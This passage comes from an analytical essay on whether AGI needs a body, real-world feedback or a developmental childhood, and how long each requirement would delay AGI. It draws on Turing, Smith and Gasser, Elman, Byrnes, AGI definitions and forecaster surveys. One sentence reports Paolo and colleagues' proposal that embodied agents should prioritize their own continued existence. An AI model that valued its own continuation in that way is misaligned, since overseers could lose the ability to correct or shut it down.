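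Sharing is the simplest of these. Every human chemist has to start from nothing, whereas a company could educate one artificial chemist and copy it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this, but copying doesn't shorten the first chemist's education. For that, the copies have to learn side by side, and here they object that a hundred cooks might all make the same bad soufflé before anyone could correct the recipe. But each cook could try a different oven temperature, and they would find the best of the hundred in a single round. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede in a footnote that this kind of search can run in parallel, and that skills branch like a tree, so a system can learn many of them at once. The time then depends on the longest branch, whereas a person has to learn chemistry, driving and cooking largely one after another.

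Training on recordings has worked better than the essay predicted. Three years after the essay appeared, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though no version of Claude had trained for 20 years. This is strong evidence that machines can acquire expert skill much faster than people when they start from text and get quick feedback from a checker. The robots that improved in an afternoon also depended on earlier training. Neither case shows how quickly machines learn when feedback takes months.

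Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a simulator is only as good as its model of reality, and that a good model of reality is much of what the learner is trying to acquire. They contrast AlphaZero, a board-game program that played 44 million games in nine hours, with Waymo, which had worked on driving for 14 years without matching people. Waymo has since matched people on safety, though it took about 17 years. Its cars are now in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Some of that time went into sensors and inventing new methods rather than waiting for feedback, but Waymo's experience still suggests that skills in which mistakes can kill may take a long time to learn.

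The essay's 40% estimate for the learning step now looks much too low for computer work. It is easier to defend for physical work, though evidence from robot fleets suggests it is also too low for physical skills that give quick feedback. Even if the learning step were certain, the essay's overall probability would rise only from 0.4% to 1%.

### The delay in each setting

The table assumes that the methods exist and that learning starts in January 2027. It gives the delay in years if everything else AGI needs is ready at the start of 2029 or 2035. The numbers of rounds are guesses, except in the first row, which uses the number from OpenAI Five. Each row with a longer wait includes two weeks for retraining. The physical rows assume a month's wait and 10,000 robots gathering 500 years of experience per round, which takes 18 days.

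| Setting | Rounds | Time per round | Total in years | Delay (2029) | Delay (2035) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer work, results within a minute | 260,000 | 1 minute | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer work, results after four months | 20 | 4.5 months | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Simulated bodies, with a real check each round | 10 | 1.5 months | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical bodies only | 20 | 2 months | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
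| Physical bodies only | 100 | 2 months | 16.7 | 14.7 | 8.7 |

Slow computer work causes a longer delay than 20 rounds with physical robots, because the delay comes from waiting for results and not from having a body. But 5.5 years is probably too long an estimate for the assessor. Insurers have files on millions of closed claims, so a system can judge an old case and immediately check how it ended. Some real waiting would remain, because the files show only the results of decisions people actually made. Human assessors also wait four months for results, so one with seven years' experience has been through only about 20 rounds. The likely delay for digital interaction as a whole is therefore zero, or perhaps a year or two if AGI has to master work with very slow feedback.

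The figure for simulated bodies depends on a simulator that handles touch, liquids and slow consequences well enough to practise in, and no such simulator exists yet. If inventing one took five years, learning would finish in the spring of 2033. That would delay AGI by about four years for someone who expects the rest of what it needs by 2029, and still not at all for someone who expects the rest by 2035.

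If general intelligence requires a physical body, the delay depends on how many slow rounds of learning it needs. A delay of more than a decade would require something like a hundred rounds that each take weeks to show a result and must be done in sequence. Most skills for handling objects show results sooner, since a dropped glass is obvious immediately. If a round took a day, a thousand rounds would take less than three years, and a delay of about a year would be a reasonable guess for 2029.

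## The claim that general intelligence needs a developmental history, and how long that would take

A learner that practises in rounds can begin with any skill it likes. Defenders of the development thesis think it would get little from most of them, because an experience teaches much only to a learner that earlier experiences have prepared. On their view a machine has to grow up as well as practise. Their argument adds three premises:

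1. The same experiences in a different order produce a less capable mind.
2. A learner that skips the early stages never makes up for them.
3. Nobody can install the end state directly, whether by writing it, copying it or reaching it some other way.

If only the first premise is true, the delay is trivial, since engineers can sort recordings of people pouring water from easiest to hardest in an afternoon. If the second is also true, they must include the splashing and dropping that come before pouring, which adds work but not necessarily delay. If the third is true as well, they can't avoid those stages by building or copying a machine that already pours well. Even together, the three premises don't determine how long a stage lasts. A delay of decades requires a further premise, that a machine must go through its stages at about the speed a child does.

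### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine like a child began as a way to save time. Turing (1950) guessed that a program that could pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it if none of their work had to be discarded. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain had so little built-in mechanism that an imitation of it would be fairly easy to program and could then be taught the rest. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

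Turing is an odd precursor of the development thesis because he accepted none of its three premises. He thought sixty programmers could write the adult mind directly, without a childhood, though it would be slow. He was also open to building in some of the adult mind from the start, and considered a child machine with a complete system of logical inference. In an earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he described "unorganized" machines and suggested that an infant's cortex was one. He trained one such machine with rewards and punishments until its organisation resembled that of the ACE, a computer he had designed, which engineers could also build from drawings without any training.

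Turing anticipated two things that affect how long an upbringing takes, the speed of teaching and the failure of early designs. If a pupil learns only from rewards and punishments, their number limits how much information it can receive. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. Turing therefore wanted the machine to understand orders in some language as well. He also did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Evolution works in a similar way, but an experimenter can look for the cause of a weakness instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Turing did not estimate how many tries this would take.

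### Six lessons from babies

*The Development of Embodied Cognition* (Smith and Gasser, 2005) makes the best-developed case for the first two premises. Linda Smith is the psychologist behind the embodiment hypothesis, and Michael Gasser is a computer scientist. They draw six lessons from babies for people who build intelligent agents: use several senses at once, develop in steps, live in a physical world, explore without a goal, grow up among people who help, and learn a language.

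In one of their examples, nine-month-old babies try to get a toy out from under a box with one open side. They do better when the box is opaque, because when it is transparent they reach straight for the toy and hit the wall. Researchers gave some eight-month-olds transparent buckets to play with at home and told the parents only to put them in the toy box. A month later, those babies quickly found the opening in the transparent box, while babies who had played with opaque buckets still failed. The first group had learned by touch what a solid transparent surface looks like.

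The second lesson, about steps, matters most here. For their first few months babies mostly look and listen. Then they begin to reach, which lets them see, feel and hear the same object at once, and some months later they crawl, which changes what they see again. Each new ability gives them new material to learn from. Smith and Gasser don't think a baby that looked, listened, reached and walked from the first day would become an equally intelligent two-year-old, and they cite experiments on animals. When researchers opened kittens' eyes early, the kittens' sense of smell developed abnormally, and so did their later coordination of smell and sight. Disturbing the order in which owls develop hearing and vision leaves them worse at locating things by either sense.

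These experiments are better evidence than the fact that babies go through stages, because researchers changed the order and observed the result. They are still only indirect evidence about general intelligence, because the damage was to particular senses in brains growing on a biological timetable, and a machine's network doesn't have to stop adjusting at any particular age.

Other findings in the same paper make the stages look fairly flexible. In a study of four babies learning to reach, the placid ones had to learn to lift their arms and the excitable ones had to learn to stop flapping them, but all four ended up reaching in much the same way. Blind children form comparable ideas of space through other senses. Babies who move around early in walkers also pass the hidden-toy test earlier. Toddlers usually start learning four to nine words a day at around 18 to 20 months, once they have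 worked out, among other things, that names for solid objects tend to go with shape. Children learned words faster when researchers taught them such patterns directly.

So the order of the stages may be real, but their timing can change, and at least one stage seems to be optional. Smith and Gasser believe that moving around profoundly changes how infants think, but the children with spinal muscular atrophy in Rivière's experiments understood space as well as other children did, even though they had never crawled or walked.

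A more everyday argument for a childhood is that it speeds up later learning. LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, objects to comparing those hours directly with Waymo's enormous training data, because the teenager also has a lifetime of experience to draw on.

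That is a good reason to think that early learning matters, but machines now show the same pattern without a childhood. Generalist AI's robots needed about an hour of practice on each simple task after their model had trained on recordings of people working. The recordings gave the robots the kind of background that a learner driver gets from seventeen years of ordinary life, and the company could feed them in as fast as its computers could process them.

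### Historical embodiment and living systems

Some philosophers and biologists include a system's history in their definition of embodiment. *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) sorts the definitions into six groups. The loosest requires only that a system and its surroundings affect each other. A granite outcrop in Antarctica meets this definition, because the wind wears away the rock and the rock diverts the wind. "Historical embodiment" is narrower and requires that the fit between a system and its surroundings result from their past interaction. One version, from the cognitive scientist Alexander Riegler, counts a system as embodied if it became competent in the environment in which it developed.

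A machine could meet this requirement without anything like a human childhood. Riegler himself allows that computer programs could qualify if they organised themselves instead of following an explicit design, and Ziemke agrees that the definition doesn't exclude software. A language model that became good at programming by running its code and reading the error messages could reasonably be called historically embodied in a computer.

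The strictest definition of the kind of body a mind needs admits only living things. It descends from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who observed that people assemble a machine from finished parts, whereas an organism starts as a whole and grows its parts. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later called living systems "autopoietic", meaning that they continually produce the components they consist of, as a cell makes its own membrane. Many enactivists hold that only such self-maintaining systems have minds. This goes well beyond the form of enactivism that Chalmers discussed, which holds that thinking involves movement.

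Part of the appeal is that a living thing has something to lose. Paolo and colleagues draw on a related idea when they say that embodied agents should prioritize their own continued existence and learn the value of truth that way, but their agents could be routers or robots. For a strict enactivist, no amount of training would be enough. Ziemke argues that development preserves a system's autonomy but can't create it, so longer or better development can't make a robot autonomous if it wasn't already. He doesn't rule out an artificial living system, perhaps one made from self-repairing materials.

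This view is no use for forecasting because it provides no length for the upbringing, no list of steps towards artificial life and no way to tell how many remain. It is compatible with AGI in 2060, in 2600 or never. It is also unclear what being alive would add. Ziemke concedes that equating life with cognition avoids the question of what makes human thought special, since a bacterium is alive too. Claude, which does not maintain itself as a living thing does, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Replying that Claude wasn't really thinking would not help a forecaster.

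### What a copy of a grown mind would lack

Nearly all the evidence for the development thesis is evidence that humans become intelligent by growing up. The thesis makes a much stronger claim, that nothing could become intelligent any other way. Bakshi recognizes this gap and tries to close it by keeping a requirement only if at least two independent research traditions support it. This helps less than it might, because anthropologists, lawyers and developmental psychologists all study humans. Their agreement can strengthen a claim about humans, but it doesn't show that the claim applies to anything else.

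The earlier example of a copied network that had never sensed anything can be adapted to test the stronger claim more directly. In this version, engineers raise a machine through whatever childhood a defender of the thesis chooses, until it can pour water, argue a point and assess insurance claims like a competent adult. They then copy its mind onto a second, identical machine, which can immediately do everything the first can. The second machine has had no childhood, though it may seem to remember one. If the first machine is generally intelligent, so is the second, and therefore an intelligent machine doesn't need a developmental history of its own.

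One objection is that the copy's thoughts would not mean the same thing. Millhouse and colleagues describe two species of frog with the same circuit for detecting small moving things. The signal means "fly" in one species and "ant" in the other because of where each lives and what it evolved to eat, not because of anything inside the frog's head. If meaning depends on the past in this way, a copy with no past might mean something different by "water", or nothing at all. Even then, it would still stop pouring when the glass was full. Aizawa made a related complaint at the Santa Fe workshop, that radical versions of embodiment often confuse thinking with its causes.

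The defender can retreat to the weaker claim that some ancestor of every intelligent machine must have grown up. This claim is sensible and survives the copying case, but it no longer supports strong necessity. A grown mind's file is a list of numbers, and nothing in principle prevents another method from producing the same list, just as drawings and schooling could both produce an ACE. The defender can still claim that, in practice, people won't find a good list unless they raise something.

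The delay also depends on who counts as an ancestor. Language models learned from text by people who had childhoods, and Vong and colleagues trained a network on recordings from one child's head camera. If this kind of inheritance is enough, today's systems already have it and the delay is zero. Anyone who predicts a delay has to argue that the ancestor must be a machine, and explain what a grown machine can pass to its copies that adults can't pass to a machine through their words, pictures and movements.

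### Whether order matters when machines learn

Experiments on neural networks can test the first premise without studying babies. The classic ones are by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who reported them first in *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small* (1991) and more fully in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). He trained small networks to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences had clauses inside them, such as "the boys who the dog chases run". To predict "run" and not "runs", a network has to retain the information that "boys" is plural while it processes the clause about the dog.

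Elman found that networks failed to learn the grammar when they were trained on the full range of sentences with their full memory from the start. They succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complicated ones, or when he showed them everything but limited their memory at first and let it grow. A network that forgets after a few words can't learn anything from a long sentence, so it learns short patterns first and can use them when its memory improves. Elman suggested that young children's limitations may help them learn language, and are perhaps even necessary for some things.

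Smith and Gasser cite such results to support their second lesson, and say that some critics dismissed the results as cheating. More seriously, other researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, found that similar networks could learn such languages without starting on simplified sentences, and that holding back the complicated ones often made learning worse. In a longer 1999 paper, they added that this disadvantage grew as the artificial language became more like English, with restrictions on which nouns go with which verbs. If dogs can chase but boys can't bark, the meaning of the words helps a network connect each verb with its subject, even in a long sentence.

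Researchers have since tried this on a larger scale. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition first held in 2023, asks entrants to train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. Ordering the text from easy to hard was one of the most popular ideas in the first year, but Alex Warstadt and the other organisers reported that it was largely unsuccessful, with modest gains in some cases. The best entry changed the network's design instead.

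Poor early training can do lasting harm, however. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported in 2019 that image-recognition networks have something like the critical periods of young animals. They blurred the pictures for the first part of training, much as a cataract blurs a baby's sight, then gave each network a full course of training on sharp ones. If the blur had lasted long enough, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on sharp pictures. Turning the early pictures upside down did no such damage, so the networks seem to have needed fine detail early on, but not pictures that were the right way up.

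Language seems to be different. In 2024, Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues delayed a language model's exposure to a second language and found no sign of a critical period, the early window after which people find languages harder to learn. The model showed one only when they made it less adjustable partway through training. This suggests that the critical period comes from how human brains mature and isn't something every learner must have.

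The order of training clearly matters in one part of AI development. Robots learning to hammer and language models learning to solve problems both do better if they imitate people before they practise by trial and error. This is a kind of developmental history with two or three stages, but each stage lasts only as long as the computing takes.

Within the first of those stages, easy and hard text arrive mixed together. Paolo and colleagues complain that AI systems learn from shuffled data, whereas people learn from experiences that follow one another. A child learns to multiply before learning algebra, but a language model may train on both in the same second. Models trained largely in this way have proved theorems that nobody else could. Leshem Choshen and colleagues found in 2022 that language models with different designs and starting points learn points of grammar in much the same order.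 A learner may therefore go through stages even when nobody arranges its lessons, because it can't use the hard ones at first.

### How long an upbringing would take

If a machine needs an 18-year childhood at human speed and somebody starts one in January 2027, it will finish in January 2045. If the first two children turn out badly and only the third succeeds, the three childhoods take 54 years and finish in 2081. At 100 times real speed, each takes about 66 days, and all three would be over by the middle of July 2027. In general:

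Time = m × Y/s + (m − 1) × r

Here *m* is the number of attempts made one after another, *Y* is the length of a childhood as the child experiences it, *s* is its speed, as before, and *r* is the time engineers need after each failure to work out what went wrong. The number of machines doesn't appear because each stage of development depends on the one before it, so machines can't divide the stages among themselves as they can divide the work of collecting independent recordings. A thousand one-year-olds have a thousand years of experience between them, but none of them is ready to learn what a two-year-old learns.

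Raising several machines at once can reduce the number of attempts made in sequence, though. If each design has an independent one-in-three chance of working, trying them one at a time takes three attempts on average. With ten different designs raised side by side, there is a 98% chance that at least one works within 18 years. This approach fails if all ten designs share the same mistake, which is quite likely when nobody has raised such a machine before.

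Engineers also have options that parents don't. They can stop an attempt early, since a machine that can't grasp a cup at age three probably won't become a good lawyer by 18. They can save a copy of the machine every month, so if something goes wrong at age twelve, they can return to the copy from age ten and repeat those years. They need only one success, because they can copy the adult machine as often as they like. The table leaves out redesign time and shows the delay if everything else AGI needs is ready at the start of 2029 or 2035.

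| Upbringing begun in January 2027 | Years at human speed | Ends | Delay (2029) | Delay (2035) | Time at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One succeeds, alone or among several side by side | 18 | 2045 | 16 years | 10 years | 66 days |
| One succeeds after repeating two years twice | 22 | 2049 | 20 years | 14 years | 80 days |
| Two fail by the age of three, the next succeeds | 24 | 2051 | 22 years | 16 years | 88 days |
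| Two fail at 18, the next succeeds | 54 | 2081 | 52 years | 46 years | 197 days |

The length of the delay depends almost entirely on *s*. At human speed, the development thesis gives by far the longest delays of the three, and better planning reduces them only to about 16 years. At 100 times human speed, every delay in the table is zero.

A physical robot can't grow up at 100 times real speed, because the physical events it learns from, such as a cup falling, can't be sped up. It could save some time by not sleeping. A child who is awake for an average of 14 hours a day has about 92,000 waking hours in 18 years. A robot could fit that many hours into ten and a half years if it didn't need sleep to learn and its carers worked in shifts. A simulated child could go much faster if the simulation were good enough to grow up in.

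Human carers are a less obvious obstacle to speeding up a machine's upbringing. Smith and Gasser's fifth lesson is that babies learn from partners who respond to them at once. Mothers smile when the baby smiles and coo when it coos, and many imitate their babies before their babies imitate them. If a child lived at 100 times human speed and its mother took ten seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel like about 17 minutes to the child. Human carers would therefore hold the whole upbringing to human speed. Other AI systems could take over most of the job, and a language model can already keep up a conversation far faster than any parent can type. But it is unclear whether one would make a good parent, and nobody has tried raising a machine to adulthood this way.

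Perhaps only part of a childhood has to happen in real time. If a tenth of it needs real objects and real people and the rest runs at 100 times the speed, the upbringing takes just under two years. If a hundredth does, it takes about four months. For someone who expects everything else AGI needs in 2029, the delay exceeds a decade only if well over half of the 18 years must pass at human speed, even with simulators and artificial carers available. The fact that human children take 18 years isn't enough to show this, because they are also growing physically and spend a good part of that time asleep or bored.

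### Byrnes's estimates

Byrnes gives the most detailed estimates of how long a machine's development would take, and they are useful because he takes the need for development seriously. He argues in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, "learns from scratch", much as a neural network does when it starts with random numbers. He expects AGI to come from an algorithm that learns in a similar way, and therefore to start out knowing almost nothing.

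Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, worked out the time for a childhood of 30 years, a figure he borrowed from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts:

1. Matching a brain might take about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the whole childhood takes 10²⁴ calculations.
2. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ calculations in 14 days of training.
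3. At AlphaStar's rate, the childhood would take ten times as long, or 140 days. The machine would live nearly 80 times as fast as a person.

He thought one or two full-length attempts might be enough, because developers can settle most questions with smaller experiments and often fix a disappointing model without starting over. Overall, he found it plausible, meaning only that the probability was above 25%, that training would add less than five years to the wait for AGI. He also suspected that 30 years was too many, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults.

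The calculation assumes that a brain-like algorithm would spread across many chips as easily as AlphaStar did. This might be wrong, because brain cells send one another so many messages that, by one 2015 estimate, supercomputers of the time couldn't quite keep up with a single brain in real time. Byrnes replied that most of the brain's connections are short, so most messages would never leave a chip. By his rough figures, this cuts the traffic between chips about a thousandfold.

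A reader's comment led Byrnes to ask whether several machines could share one childhood. Ten copies of a machine with the mind of an eight-year-old might each spend an hour differently, with one reading about trucks, another watching a programme about baking and a third building a sandcastle in virtual reality. The question is whether engineers could then combine everything the ten had learned in a single mind. Byrnes guessed that machine-learning engineers would say yes and biologists would say no. The reader answered that animals have never been able to split and merge, so biology provides no evidence about whether their way of learning would allow it. The 96 robots that learned to pack phones through one shared model did something similar, on a much narrower task.

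Byrnes was cautiously optimistic about merging, but he thought some things have to be learned in order, as people learn multiplication before exponents and exponents long before advanced algebra. He didn't know how much of a childhood is like that. If the longest chain of lessons that depend on one another takes five of the 18 years, then even an unlimited number of machines, merged every evening, would need five years at human speed instead of 18. The limit would be the length of that chain rather than the total amount of experience.

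Four years later, in *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) gave a shorter estimate, guessing that training from "birth" to adult level will take perhaps a couple of weeks. He assumes a speed-up of at least 100 times, from faster processing, parallel learning and avoiding the time that people waste. His estimate needs more than 100 times, since fitting 18 years into two weeks takes a speed-up of about 470, and fitting 30 years takes nearly 800. He argues for such a short training time mostly from incentives, saying that nobody would sit through a year of training if a few months' work on the software could make it much shorter.

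Byrnes doesn't think the childhood has to be bodily. He expects programmers to train such a system on videos, books and virtual worlds, then add a little practice with real objects at the end, which is almost exactly the order Bakshi calls an inversion. He argues that people who have spent their lives in the real world quickly learn to get around in virtual reality, so the reverse should work too. But moving from a rich world to a simplified one may well be easier than the reverse, which weakens his argument. He also considers whether a machine would need tens of thousands of hours, one after another, of handling objects and talking to people. He thinks this is highly unlikely, and even 30,000 hours would take a robot running nonstop only about three and a half years.

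Most of the wait he expects is for the algorithm, which nobody has discovered yet. In 2025 he put its arrival "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050. He then expects at most two years between the first version that looks relevant to AGI and a system far beyond human ability. If he is right that AGI needs this algorithm, someone who expects everything else to be ready by 2029 should expect a delay of roughly one to 21 years. The few weeks of childhood would add very little to that.

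Part of his reason for thinking that AGI needs a new algorithm has held up poorly. He predicted that language models would remain ordinary productivity aids, like a programmer's editing software, and would never become autonomous researchers. They still work under human direction, but by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Such systems could also help find the algorithm he thinks AGI needs. Someone who replied to his 2025 essay argued that early, weaker versions of a new method would probably work in combination with language models, and that almost any method can mix imitation with trial and error. In that case, the first AI to go through a developmental period might already be able to read when it starts.

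A defender who accepts Byrnes's dates for the algorithm (2030 to 2050) but insists on an 18-year childhood at human speed would expect that childhood to end between 2048 and 2068. For someone who expects the other requirements for AGI to be met in 2029, this is a delay of 19 to 39 years.

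## When AGI is defined to include physical work

A machine needs something like hands to cook dinner, even if the data, interaction and development theses about how a mind becomes generally intelligent are all false. The online essay *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* calls it "a tautology" that embodied tasks require embodiment. Whether cooking counts towards AGI is a choice about what to measure. If it counts, AGI needs a body, but this follows from the definition and is not evidence about minds.

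Whether AGI must do physical work is a separate question from whether intelligence needs a body to develop. One machine might learn everything it needs from text and use a robot only to carry out physical tasks, such as making an omelette. Another might need ten years of handling objects to develop good judgement, even if it then only reads contracts on a computer.

The essay also raises two intermediate cases. One is whether an AI that runs a kitchen by giving instructions to human chefs counts as AGI. The other is a system trained only on pictures and language that can take over any robot and operate it at least as well as a person steering it remotely. That system could do physical work without ever having had a body of its own. Under a definition that counts cooking, "AGI needs a robot" might mean only that somebody has to connect one.

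The delays worked out so far are the time needed to supply something a mind is missing. This section uses "the gap" for a different quantity, the time between cognitive AGI and AGI that includes physical work. The gap can't be negative, because AGI that includes physical work must also be able to do computer work.

### What the definitions count

Most published definitions of AGI leave out physical work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared nine definitions and drew six principles from them. One is that AGI should cover cognitive tasks, including learning new ones, but not physical tasks. Morris and colleagues say physical ability makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite for AGI. They leave open whether general intelligence needs a body, since a system may still need embodiment to gain the knowledge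 for some cognitive tasks.

The clearest exception among the nine is a set of five tests that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed in 2022, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. This is a harder version of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. OpenAI's charter is ambiguous because it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and plenty of valuable work is physical. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

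"Most" may matter more than "physical" in the charter's definition. If a third of all work by value were physical, a system that did all the rest would be doing most of the work. It would not qualify if the charter required all valuable work.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities, worth 10% each, drawn from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that this definition leaves out the theory's six physical or sensory domains. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

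The tests that Hendrycks and colleagues propose still require knowledge of physical things. In one, the system must say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, and in another, which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. The data thesis could therefore be true of AGI in this sense, even though the system never has to move anything. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

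A more recent framework from Google DeepMind does include some physical ability. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties, and one of them, the ability to generate outputs, includes controlling "a body or robotic actuators". They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. But that faculty also covers writing, speaking and using a computer. If evaluators average the task scores, a system with no motor control could still beat the typical adult by writing and talking well.

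| Definition | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | No, though it makes a system more general |
| Marcus's five tests | Yes, as cooking |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Replacement AI | Yes |
| Burnell and colleagues | Partly, as motor control |

Some researchers contributed to more than one row, so the rows don't represent rival camps. Marcus proposed the cooking test but also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves it out, and Morris co-authored the framework that lists motor control. A forecast for "AGI" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which row's definition it uses.

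### What surveys and forecasts show

Physical work probably has little to do with the gap of about 70 years between two forecasts by AI researchers, the most quoted figure that appears to measure how long requiring it would delay AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, 774 respondents estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

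The earlier date already covers manual work, since "every task" includes wiring a house, so manual work can't explain why the other date is later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers another explanation, that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But both survey questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which rules out that explanation.

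Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so they suspect that much of the gap comes from how they framed the questions. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have thought about adoption despite the instruction. The survey also asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers just before asking about all occupations, and thinking through real jobs may have made people more cautious.

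Another result from the survey counts against the physical explanation. Respondents to the occupations question named a job they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, and then management and the arts. Construction and repair did not make the top five, though people thinking mainly about physical work would surely have named such jobs more often.

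The survey's questions about single tasks allow a cleaner comparison. Researchers expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, or about 2040, and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. They got the order wrong as well as the dates. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, 24 years ahead of the forecast, while electricians still wire houses.

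A newer survey limits AGI to non-physical work and still produces late forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of prediction.

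So a definition without physical work produced a date three years later than a 2023 definition that included it. The later definition set a high bar in other ways, and forecasters were asked when a panel would agree that a system had met it, which could take longer than building the system. The forecasters may also underestimate the speed of AI progress in general. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

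One question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will arrive, and requires that the system be able to, among other things, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions when equipped with suitable hands. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median answer moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Another Metaculus question, about a "weakly general" system, has no robotics condition, but its other tests are easier too, so the difference between the two dates would not isolate the effect of robotics.

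People disagree most about robots when the milestone is more demanding, an AI that no longer needs people at all and so would have to run its own mines and factories and do its own repairs. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra says this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. In his experience, such things "always take longer than you think they will".

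### Moravec's paradox

Lee's intuition is a version of an old observation in robotics. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that evolution has been improving animals' sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent and seems hard only because people aren't yet good at it.

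Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, thinks this is incomplete, because basic communication is old too and computers are far better at it than people. He rebuilds the argument in steps:

1. The brain's connections hold something like 100 terabytes of information. The genome holds about 400 megabytes, or 250,000 times less, so it can't contain what an adult knows.
2. Evolution must therefore have worked on how the brain learns, and each person acquires the rest in a lifetime.
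3. AI systems already match or exceed the brain in computing power and data. Where people still do better, the brain must have better learning algorithms.
4. Those algorithms should be best for skills that are both old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, because evolution had the time and the pressure to refine them. Seeing, grasping and walking meet both conditions.

He adds that a rough way to spot such skills is to look for abilities that vary little between people. Evolution leaves little variation in abilities it has refined heavily, so nearly everyone is good at them and they look easy. For example, people differ very little in how well they pick up a cup, but enormously in how well they do mathematical research.

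From this he predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering and some of the arts. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later. He doesn't think working in person protects a job, since teachers and pharmacists work in person but need little dexterity. His predictions about mathematics and software, published in December 2024, have held up very well.

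The essay gives no dates. Four months later, Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years for automating all remote work, and his reasoning in the essay implies that plumbing would take longer.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers instead focus on interesting tasks and ignore those that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

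Suppose there are 400 tasks, of which 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. Across all 400, knowing how hard a task is for people doesn't help you predict how hard it is for machines. If you leave out the first 200, the two kinds of difficulty look like perfect opposites.

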